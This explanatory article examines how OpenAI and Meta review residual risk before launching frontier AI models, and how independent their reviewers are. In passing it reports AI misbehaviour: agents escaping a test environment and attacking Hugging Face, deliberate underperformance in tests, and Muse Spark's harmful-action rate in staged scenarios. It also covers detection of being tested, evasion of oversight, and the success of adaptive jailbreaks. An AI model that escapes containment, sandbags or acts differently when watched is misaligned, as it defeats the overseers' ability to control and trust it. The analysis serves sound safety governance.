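# Who reviews the remaining risk before an AI model is launched, when they do it, and how independent they are

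## What is residual-risk review, and where does it sit in a model launch?

In a residual-risk review, usually held shortly before launch, an AI company judges whether the danger a new model still poses with all its safeguards in place is acceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, do this for extreme harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs its review, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies deal with lesser harms through other checks.

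A public swimming pool illustrates the basic terms. The risk of drowning in a pool with no fence, depth markings or lifeguard is the pre-safeguard risk. The fence, markings and lifeguard are safeguards. A child can still go under while the lifeguard is watching the other end. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to open the pool with it.

Suppose a chatbot knows enough biology to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Its developers measure the pre-safeguard risk on a version that does not refuse such questions. Then they train the model to decline, add a classifier (a separate program that screens questions and answers) and watch accounts for suspicious use. Some people will still get through by rewording a question or cutting it into harmless-looking pieces. Acceptance criteria define how many is tolerable. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*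 gives, as an illustration, a bar of 80% safe responses on one biology test set, which would allow unsafe answers to up to one in five dangerous questions.

Residual risk also depends on how the company releases the model. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download them and try to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The same model carries a different residual risk if people can use it only through the company's website.

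### A launch from start to finish

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and warns that safety practice in frontier AI often departs from the established frameworks. A model launch still goes through roughly these stages in that order.

Work starts before the model is finished. Meta writes down what it expects the model to be able to do, how much computing power it will need and how it will reach users, and picks a "reference class" of comparable models to measure it against. Specialists then do threat modelling, which means working out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. In one of Meta's scenarios, a small group with low or moderate skills succeeds at complex chemical or biological work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic,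 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists workshops, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the study of comparable technologies among the methods for threat modelling.

Capability tests show whether the model could do what such a scenario requires of it. Testers typically use a version without safeguards and give it good tools, because they want to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. They start with tests that take few resources and move on to more demanding ones. For cyberattacks, Meta begins with simple hacking puzzles and allows the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category stays in the lowest risk band. If it reaches 75% in any category, it gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta holds back the planned deployment until harder and more realistic tests are complete. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability,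 because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

The company must then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Scores alone do not settle this decision. At OpenAI, the results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from across the company. The SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study. If it finds the model below the threshold, it may recommend no further action, so a mistake can leave a dangerous model's safeguards without closer review.

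For a model above the threshold, OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, and decide how to measure the safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. They use refusals, monitoring or restricted access against malicious users, and oversight of the model's actions and tight limits on its access against a misaligned model, which is one that causes harm of its own accord. Testers then attack the safeguards, and how hard they try depends on how the model will be released. Meta, for example, assumes that users of a closed model will try to trick it, and that users of published weights may also retrain it.

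The residual-risk review itself begins only at this point. OpenAI's reviewers read a Safeguards Report, which contains the routes to harm, the evidence for each safeguard, an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limits of the information. Meta usually runs another threat-modelling exercise, this time taking the safeguards into account. OpenAI has also begun to work towards safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI's SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose stronger ones or a different form of release.

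A decision-maker then accepts the residual risk or sends the model back. When the company releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a report on the tests and safeguards, and its staff continue to monitor for misuse and failed safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Recording those conditions in advance makes monitoring much more useful.

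A model can go through this review more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment to the company's staff, and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Who produces the evidence, who reviews it and who decides

Reviewing a model and approving it are different acts, often done by different people. "The safety group reviewed the model" therefore doesn't mean that the group approved it.

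The clearest statement of the split is in the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which OpenAI has since replaced. A Preparedness team ran the tests and wrote monthly reports. The SAG weighed that evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive named, made the decision, and the board could reverse it. Leadership could also decide without the SAG, which had no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the second version, keeps the same separation, with the SAG assessing residual risk and making recommendations to leadership.

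The review means something different when a model's builders take part in it. At Meta, the research or product teams that made the model or will ship it help review its residual risk. Meta adds "a multidisciplinary team of reviewers as needed", and a senior executive is responsible for approval.

### Many kinds of expertise, and why that is not independence

The review is multidisciplinary because people in different fields can spot different problems. An engineer can tell whether the tested version is the one about to ship. A security specialist reads the same report as an attacker would and looks for attacks that nobody tried. It probably takes someone with laboratory experience to say whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work or leaves out the step that beginners get wrong. Lawyers know what the company must document and report, and policy staff follow what governments expect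 and how misuse is changing. Product managers know the launch plan. A biologist who finds the risk acceptable in a plain chat window may not know that the same model will ship with web browsing and file uploads.

Meta lists engineering, product management, compliance and privacy, security, legal and policy as examples of the fields involved in the risk assessment that informs the review. None of these examples is a natural science, although Meta works with outside experts on its biological tests.

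Reviewers with varied expertise are more likely to catch a risk that one team would miss, but that variety doesn't make them independent. Six reviewers from six departments may all answer to the executive who promised the launch date, while a single outside biologist can be entirely independent and still miss a flaw in the network's security. OpenAI wanted its 2023 advisory group to have "a sufficient diversity of perspectives and technical expertise", but it also had the company's leadership appoint every member and the chair, which did little to make the group independent.

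Large companies, especially banks, have long divided responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". The first line is the people who run the business, who are responsible for controlling the risks they take. The second line, made up of risk managers and compliance officers, sets rules for the first and questions its judgement. The third line, internal auditors, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, which makes it harder for managers to suppress the findings.

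In an AI company, the builders would be the first line and a standing safety or risk group would be the second. The second line would do the residual-risk review. The review's value would come from what bank supervisors call "effective challenge", which is criticism that comes from informed, objective people and can change the outcome. The auditors would check afterwards whether the review took place as the policy describes, but they would not vote on a particular launch.

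A safety team that builds a safeguard, such as a classifier, and then decides whether it is good enough is working in both of the first two lines. Meta says it uses a "Lines of Defense" model, with an internal governance function that periodically reviews its risk management and a board that provides oversight, but its description of the model does not specify which team belongs to which line.

### Five questions about a reviewer's independence

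Independence has several parts, and a reviewer can be strong on one and weak on another. An employee may have access to everything but be unable to publish any findings, while an academic with a public account can publish freely but has only the access that any user has. Five questions help compare reviewers on these parts.

1. Who appoints and pays the reviewer? A company can reassign an employee, and it can decline to renew an outside firm's contract. Membership of OpenAI's advisory group rotated yearly under the 2023 text, and OpenAI's leadership chose whom to reappoint.

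2. To whom does the reviewer report? The answer could be the head of the product, the chief executive, a committee of the board or a public authority. It matters most when reviewer and launch team disagree, because the person at the top of the reporting line hears the objection and may also be the person who wants the launch.

3. What may the reviewer see? Some get only the finished model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post of November 2026, names four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) as embedded evaluators, assessors who work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors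 but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

4. Can the reviewer stop or delay a launch? A veto is the strongest power. A right to insist on more tests is weaker, though it may cost the company weeks. Many reviewers can only advise, and a decision-maker can overrule advice the same afternoon.

5. May the reviewer publish? Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. An adverse finding that outsiders can read puts some pressure on a company even when the reviewer has no vote.

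### How the practice entered AI

Formal reviews of this kind are only a few years old. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and the first company policy dates from that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy at about that time, and OpenAI followed in December with the beta framework.

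That early text, since replaced, turned the comparison of risk before and after safeguards into a simple rule. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on the model with and without its safeguards and to grade the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, and the SAG now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The older rule was less exact than it looks, since OpenAI itself called its risk levels speculative. But an outsider could compare a published grade with a published limit, and it is harder to check a finding that safeguards are sufficient.

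Governments encouraged the practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish policies of this kind. Four more companies have joined since. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. All twelve described deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not.

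The law has recently begun to shape these documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests.

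## How do reviewers judge the risk that remains after safeguards?

OpenAI and Meta have described how they use evidence about a model to judge its residual risk. OpenAI's staff build an argument one safeguard at a time, and its reviewers decide whether the whole argument is strong enough. Meta's staff return to their threat scenarios and ask whether the model, with its safeguards working, would still contribute substantially to causing one. Both methods rely heavily on judgement, and neither requires the company to publish a probability of disaster.

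### OpenAI's two reports

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the contents of the two reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads. OpenAI was preparing a revision in August 2026 that may have changed the details.

The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and anything the reviewers should know before relying on them. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold in OpenAI's policy. A score above the indicative threshold is not conclusive, so the SAG also considers how sound the test was and can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities, or a study in a real laboratory.

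The Safeguards Report lists each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it and the evidence that they work. OpenAI expects the evidence to support at least one of three claims for every plausible known route by which malicious users could cause such harm: the model is robust, so users cannot get the dangerous help from it; monitoring catches misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale; or the company gives access only to people it has good reason to trust.

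Each claim about safeguards needs its own kind of evidence. For robustness, testers record how often they get a harmful answer and what resources they needed to get it. For monitoring, the useful figures are the share of harmful requests that the monitors catch, the share of alarms that are real, and the time staff take to act on an alarm. For restricted access, OpenAI would widen the group of users in steps and watch for abuse. A model that might cause harm of its own accord needs other tests, such as training an agent to misbehave and checking whether the monitors detect it.

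The SAG weighs the two reports together with the threat model and the risk that other companies' models already pose. To recommend a launch, it has to be confident that the safeguards meet the "sufficiently minimize" standard, for which OpenAI gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on a forum, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This complaint is fair, because staff must set a required level for every safeguard but the framework contains none of those levels, so an outsider can't check whether staff chose them before they saw the results. OpenAI could publish the level it used for each launch, even though a single figure for all launches would be hard to defend, since the same refusal rate means one thing for vetted laboratories and another for the general public.

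OpenAI also expects most launches to reuse safeguards it has already tested. That saves work, but reviewers then have to ask whether the old results still hold for a more capable model.

### Why lower scores after safeguards prove little

In 2025 OpenAI abandoned the before-and-after comparison in its 2023 framework. It called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and moved to testing each safeguard. OpenAI didn't explain the flaw at length, but an example shows it. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 dangerous biology questions correctly before its developers add safeguards, and 2 afterwards. The model still has the knowledge but refused the questions as the testers worded them, so the score of 2 is a poor guide to how it would respond to someone trying hard to get an answer.

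The same test misses safeguards that apply to users rather than to the model's answers. If the company starts checking users' identities and closing suspicious accounts, the score stays at 2 even though the real risk has fallen. A capability test can therefore understate or overstate the risk of a safeguarded model.

Meta still compares test results with and without safeguards. It evaluated Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, "before and after applying protections", and its framework provides for repeating cyber tests with filters, usage limits and monitoring switched on. The comparison can reveal a safeguard that doesn't work at all, or a topic that no safeguard covers. It misleads only if reviewers treat the lower score with safeguards on as the most a determined attacker could obtain, and Meta also tests its safeguards under attack.

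### Meta's threat scenarios and pass marks

In Meta's second threat-modelling exercise, staff assess whether the model, with its safeguards in place, could "substantially contribute" to any of Meta's threat scenarios, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. They use the tests from training, the tests of the safeguards, and evaluations and reported incidents from other relevant models. If they find that the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario, the residual risk is "moderate or lower" and Meta can release the model.

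Meta adopted this wording in April 2026. Before then, a model counted as high or critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning it was an essential factor. The new test should put more models in those categories. In the same revision, however, Meta changed the response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the response to a critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". A high rating now leads to a judgement about safeguards, and the safety of the release depends heavily on that judgement being right.

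Meta also gives some pass marks, which it calls illustrative. For BioTIER, which Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes as a test of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, the mark is 80% safe responses, including refusals. It drops to 40% under a portfolio of typical attacks. These marks would allow unsafe answers to about 100 and 300 prompts, respectively. Meta does not specify whether a model must reach 40% against each attack or on average across them. If the mark is an average, a model could pass even if one attack nearly always works.

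These percentages measure the share of individual answers that are safe, but a determined person can ask more than once. If each attempt had a 40% chance of a safe response, independently of the others, the chance of five safe responses in a row would be about 1%. One unsafe answer would still leave a person far from having a weapon, but a mark as low as 40% is defensible only if another safeguard, such as account monitoring, stops people who keep trying. Meta says it may raise the marks where a model's abilities or the form of release increase the risk.

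For loss of control, Meta asks for a score of at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, and a rate of no more than 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions in staged situations. These thresholds apply once a model can usually complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a malicious task unnoticed alongside the one its user requested. Because the situations are staged, the Agentic Misalignment rate is not a forecast of behavior in ordinary use. Meta does not explain why it set the limit at 50% rather than, say, 20%.

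### Safety margins and "cannot rule out"

Tests can miss a model's abilities, so a careful reviewer leaves a safety margin between the measured risk and the most risk the company will accept. Engineers do the same when they give a lift for eight people a cable that would hold many more. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept residual risk. The framework does not specify their size, but it gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

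The example matters because many tests can indicate that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous. A model that fails a set of easy laboratory questions probably can't guide a novice through a real experiment, but one that answers them all may or may not be able to. Strong models often pass such tests, which leaves their risk uncertain, and a "cannot rule out" rule then puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the model safe. Meta applies the same principle by making its first round of tests sensitive and accepting some false alarms.

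The rule also helps with models that may hide what they can do. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI would have its staff either find a testing method that overcomes this or work from a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that a model named Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyber capability, the company's highest. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that evidence as one reason for urgent work on monitoring and containment.

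Assuming the higher level when a model's abilities are uncertain is the easier kind of caution, because it commits the company to safeguards and not to cancelling the launch. The equivalent rule for residual risk would be to hold a model back until reviewers could rule out that its safeguards would fail. Neither OpenAI nor Meta goes that far, and perhaps no model could pass such a test. OpenAI asks for confidence in the safeguards, while Meta asks for "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards for a high-risk biology model can withstand attack.

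The margin needed also depends on which harm the reviewers consider. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the "severe harm" of the Preparedness Framework. Safeguards that make the larger disaster acceptably unlikely might still leave the smaller one too likely.

### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, for instance that offering this model in a chat app will not substantially help a novice make a known pathogen. Narrower claims support it: users cannot get the critical steps from the model, monitors catch people who keep trying, and no other important route to harm exists. Test results or other evidence support each narrower claim. A reviewer can then point to the claim with the weakest support, which is harder with a long list of scores.

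OpenAI's 2025 framework already has much of the structure of a safety case in its tables, which list claims beside safeguards and possible tests. OpenAI has since introduced a safety case process that begins to apply while a model is still in training. Meta plans to develop safety cases for loss of control before its models show the more advanced abilities it tests for, and to use them to decide between a high and a critical rating.

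The claim that no other route exists is usually the hardest to support. OpenAI's standard covers "all plausible known" routes, and Meta concedes that it cannot claim to have foreseen every scenario. A safety case can have excellent evidence on every route it covers and still omit the one that matters. Its writers also tend to want it to succeed, or work for someone who does. A reviewer would do well to look for missing routes before checking the evidence on the routes it covers.

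### Safeguards that fail together

Companies rarely rely on a single safeguard. OpenAI describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent or limit the harm. At each stage, it evaluates whether the combination is sufficient. The answer depends partly on whether the layers fail on the same attempts, which separate tests of each layer do not measure.

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts on a model in a year. Refusal training misses 5% of them, a classifier misses 10%, and account monitoring misses 20%. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past all three. Refusal training lets 500 attempts through. If the safeguards fail independently, the classifier misses 50 of those, and monitoring misses 10 of the 50, so 10 attempts succeed.

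Now suppose that the 500 attempts that beat refusal training are the skilful ones, and that each of the other two safeguards misses half of the attempts that reach it. Then 250 get past the first of these safeguards, and 125 get past both.

| Invented figures, out of 10,000 attempts | Past refusal training | Also past the classifier | Also past monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail independently | 500 | 50 | 10 |
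| Classifier and monitoring each miss half of what beats refusal training | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Whatever beats refusal training beats everything | 500 | 500 | 500 |

All of these outcomes fit the same test scores. In each one, the classifier can miss exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts and monitoring exactly 2,000. Only the overlap between their misses changes. A reviewer who sees only the failure rates of 5%, 10% and 20% cannot tell whether to expect 10 successful attempts or 500.

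The layers' weaknesses are likely to overlap somewhat. If a team trains the refusals and the classifier on similar examples, both may be weak on the same topics or in the same languages. So reviewers have to question the assumptions as well as the scores. They need to ask whether anyone tested the whole system at once, and how often attempts that got past one layer also got past the next. They also need to question the figure of 10,000 attempts, because with 50,000 every number in the table would be five times as large.

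In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings and has its strongest models try to break containment so that staff can see whether it holds.

### How Meta reached its verdict on Muse Spark

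Meta's April 2026 report on Muse Spark gives a residual-risk verdict of "moderate or lower" and most of the reasoning behind it.

Meta first assessed Muse Spark's abilities in chemistry and biology. Experts designed tasks around the bottlenecks that would otherwise prevent someone from making or using a weapon, and testers ran them on a version of the model without its usual safety training. An answer that earned at least half the available points counted as "possibly enabling". The model reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, about half of the 16 biological tasks, and 12 of 13 tasks in planning and carrying out an attack. It had no internet access or other tools, so Meta regards these results as a lower bound. The experts sometimes disagreed about how to design tasks and what score would mean real help to an attacker. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing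 substantially to a catastrophe, and rated it high risk before safeguards.

Meta then added refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over longer periods. The table compares the results with Meta's illustrative pass marks. The BioTIER figures are for Meta AI, the finished product with its filters. The other two sets of figures are for the model by itself.

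| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, direct questions | At least 80% safe | 98.0% |
| BioTIER, under fixed attacks | At least 40% safe | About 93% to 99%, depending on the attack |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | At least 40% | 89.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment (harmful actions) | At most 50% | 47.7% |

The biology verdict looks well supported on refusals. A 98% rate leaves about 10 unsafe answers among the 501 prompts, the results held up across languages, and outside consultants thought the tests covered the known risks reasonably well. But the attacks were fixed templates, and Meta left adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, for future work. In a separate test on general harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for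 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That test did not measure the biology safeguards in Meta AI, but it suggests that fixed attacks make safeguards look stronger than they are.

Meta published no comparable figures for how well it detects and monitors biological misuse, and it withheld details of its safeguards because disclosure could weaken them. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to work out whether the layers of safeguards would fail together. The verdict also covers only use inside Meta AI, where people have no access to the weights or a programming interface. Meta postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help with novel biological weapons until a later release requires one.

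Muse Spark came closest to Meta's 50% ceiling on Agentic Misalignment, where it scored 2.3 points below the ceiling and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. The framework that sets the ceiling is dated 7 April and the report with the score came out three weeks later, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta chose the ceiling before it knew the score. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta looked for effects of this awareness on the model's behaviour and found them in 3 of 20 evaluations, but none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta's verdict on loss of control rests largely on the model's lack of skill at evading oversight, and a more capable successor might be better at it.

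Stricter safeguards can block harmless requests and use more computing power. Meta AI in its default mode refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity requests, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark without the extra defences. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Meta considers benefits as well as risks in its release decisions, so the risk it accepts depends partly on how much ordinary users would lose under a stricter safeguard.

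Meta has since built on this verdict in two reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer and is better at dual-use science, meaning work with both peaceful and harmful uses. Meta reran some of the tests, confirmed that the existing safeguards still worked, and kept the residual risk rating at "moderate or lower". The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) extends the "cannot rule out" finding to cybersecurity and gives the same residual risk rating. Reusing an earlier analysis saves work, but it also carries over any mistakes in the original.

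### When a rival has already released a similar model

Meta ran the same weapons tasks on a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download. That model reached the "possibly enabling" level on 8 of the 15 chemical tasks and 9 of the 16 biological ones, so it was about as helpful as Muse Spark. Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk. Someone could object that safeguards on Muse Spark achieve little if an attacker can use the other model.

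A clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its own safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. The clause does not change the capability threshold. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a model can count as High even if many competitors' models match it.

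The clause depends on marginal risk, which is the risk that one more model adds to what the world already faces. If a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, strict safeguards inconvenience honest users and may prevent very little harm. But a second model with that ability can still add risk if it is easier to use, or better at the step where the rival's model is weak. Marginal risk is also hard to measure. A company that struggles to measure the residual risk of its own model will struggle even more to measure the difference in risk between two models.

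Standards could also slip in stages. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but if the rival weakens its safeguards further, the minimum for OpenAI falls too, and a third company with a similar clause could follow. OpenAI must announce any change, which offers some protection because outside experts could then dispute its comparison while the model is still in use.

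## Who reviews and who decides at Meta and OpenAI?

At both Meta and OpenAI, reviewers advise an executive, who accepts the residual risk and approves the launch. Meta's reviewers are the teams that made the model or will ship it, plus other people when the company sees a need. Meta gives no one outside management a stated power to reverse the executive's decision. OpenAI has a standing review group, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and a board committee that can halt a release.

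| Task | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the model's risk level before safeguards | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | SAG |
| Review the residual risk | Research or product teams, with others "as needed" | SAG |
| Accept the risk and approve the launch | Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Reverse the approval | No one named in Meta's governance rules | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |

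### Meta's reviewers

Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk runs the process, from the first risk assessment to the published report, and answers to the Chief AI Officer. The two of them assign each model a risk level based on tests of a version without safeguards. That level determines what protection the model needs before Meta will consider a launch.

Once the safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the residual risk, and "the relevant research and/or product teams" review the assessment. The "and/or" means either kind of team could do the review alone, although a product team may not know about odd behaviour that appeared in training.

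The multidisciplinary team joins only "as needed", and Meta doesn't specify who decides that or on what grounds. If the model's builders decide, they control whether anyone else reviews their work. The extra reviewers are also the ones most likely to have no stake in the launch, so the most independent part of Meta's review is optional. Meta could fix this by requiring the wider team under set conditions, such as when a model is high risk before safeguards, as Muse Spark was.

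Other specialists and company leaders contribute earlier, to the risk assessment. Meta also withholds some of its tests from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder for them to tune a model to pass. The builders therefore don't control all the evidence. But they may be the only people who review the conclusion that the safeguards have reduced a high-risk model's risk enough for it to be released.

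Builders are an obvious choice as reviewers because they know the model best. Meta also wants senior people involved from the start, so a finding at any stage can lead to discussion in what it calls a "centralized review process". Executives who learn of a problem months before launch have time to change the product, rather than having to choose between a delay and a risk in the final week. But they may also find it harder to reject a model they have followed for months.

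### Whose approval does a Meta launch need?

Two passages in Meta's framework differ on who can approve a launch. According to the passage on the launch decision, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" may ask for more tests, require more safeguards, or approve the model. According to the passage on accountability, a launch needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, following consultation with the relevant teams.

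The two passages are compatible if the Director can send a model back for more work but only the Chief AI Officer can release it, or if the Chief AI Officer can let the Director approve routine launches. Either way, the Chief AI Officer seems to prevail in a disagreement. If the Director wants another month of attacks on the biology filters and the Chief AI Officer wants to launch, the word "or" lets the Chief AI Officer approve the model without the Director's agreement. If the Chief AI Officer has doubts, the Director can't launch the model, because the accountability passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

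If Meta changed "or" to "and", both officers would have to approve a launch, so the Director's objection could block it. This would be consistent with Meta's existing process, in which both officers assign the initial risk level.

Even then, the Director would be refusing their own boss, the Chief AI Officer, who supplies the Director's staff, money and computing power. Meta requires these resources to be sufficient for "state-of-the-art" work, which offers some protection against a quiet budget cut. But its governance rules don't specifically protect a Director who refuses a launch and then gets a poor appraisal or loses the job.

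The Chief AI Officer's other duties make the problem worse. Alexandr Wang took the post in 2025 and at the same time took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's models. Someone with both jobs has to finish the model, oversee the measurement of its dangers and decide whether those dangers are acceptable. That person has good reasons to take the risk seriously, since they would have to answer for a disaster, but probably also wants the launch more than almost anyone else at the company. Under the lines-of-defence model, which Meta says it uses, the second line is supposed to question the first, but an executive who runs both the labs and the risk staff heads both lines.

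### Meta's other checks

Meta requires a risk review for every new launch of any kind. The review must show that risks are "sufficiently mitigated" and verify that the safeguards are in place. Verification is useful because a team can promise a filter and then launch without turning it on. But Meta doesn't specify who runs the review or whether it can block a model that the Chief AI Officer has approved.

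The internal governance function that periodically reviews Meta's risk management also oversees product teams' compliance. Meta promises it enough access and resources. A periodic review might discover a skipped step only after a model has launched, when the finding could help only with later launches. Meta mentions only product teams when it describes compliance oversight, even though a research team may be the sole reviewer of a model's residual risk.

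Meta's board oversees the company's "product and regulatory compliance". Any board can overrule its executives, so Meta's directors could in principle stop a launch. But they would have to know about a problem in time, and Meta's governance rules don't describe what the board learns about a model before release.

Staff who believe that Meta has broken its own framework can report it confidentially or anonymously, under a protocol that Meta was still developing when it published the framework. Meta promises to keep them informed and to protect anyone who reports in good faith from retaliation. All reports go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. This makes sense for most problems, since these people can fix them. It works badly if an employee thinks that the Chief AI Officer approved a launch improperly, because that officer would receive the complaint. Anonymity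 is also weak protection when only five or six people knew the facts. The governance function might handle such a complaint fairly, but Meta doesn't say who that function reports to, so a direct route to the board would be safer.

Meta's published preparedness reports could clear up some of this. They have to explain each launch decision and detail the "internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment". A useful report would cover which teams reviewed the model, whether Meta called in the multidisciplinary team, and whether anyone objected. Outsiders would learn very little from a statement that Meta had followed its process, since the process allows both wide and narrow reviews. The Director is also responsible for these reports, so how candid they are depends on the same chain of command as the launch.

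### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI describes the SAG as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". Its members' main job is safety, which makes the group more independent of the launch than Meta's research and product teams. But safety staff build classifiers and monitors, so a SAG member may have to judge a safeguard that their own department built. The SAG also oversees the design and implementation of the Preparedness Framework with the head of the safety organisation.

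The April 2025 framework keeps the 2023 arrangement, in which the company's leadership appoints the members and the chair and can renew the members' one-year terms. OpenAI wants to keep some experienced members while bringing in fresh perspectives. As a side effect, leadership can replace a troublesome member without a dismissal by waiting for the term to end, which puts pressure on members. Longer terms would reduce this pressure, and appointment by the board would reduce it further.

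The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". If a member who knows virology thinks a safeguard is too weak and the chair disagrees, the group's recommendation may reflect the chair's view. OpenAI keeps a record of the reports to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. The framework doesn't require the record to include dissent, so that member's objection might never reach the person who decides.

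The SAG has very good access to evidence. Its members review the reports on capabilities and safeguards and "all other relevant materials", and they can ask for more intensive tests. They may also seek opinions from independent experts, who need not know much about AI. For example, a laboratory scientist could tell them whether the model's advice would work in the lab. Any such opinion becomes part of the evidence for the decision. But the SAG doesn't have to seek outside opinions, and OpenAI's own staff produce most of what it reads.

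The SAG decides some matters itself rather than only advising on them. It approves the threat models, which describe the routes to harm that OpenAI will test for, and it determines whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. These powers are substantial because OpenAI might not test for a danger that the threat models omit or review a model that falls outside the framework.

The group has less power over the launch itself. It can recommend a launch, more tests or stronger safeguards. It has no option to recommend against a launch, though demanding safeguards that nobody knows how to build would have the same effect. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". This is reasonable because an executive is more likely to accept a precise request than a sweeping one, but it may also push reviewers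 to ask for small changes when they have doubts about the whole launch.

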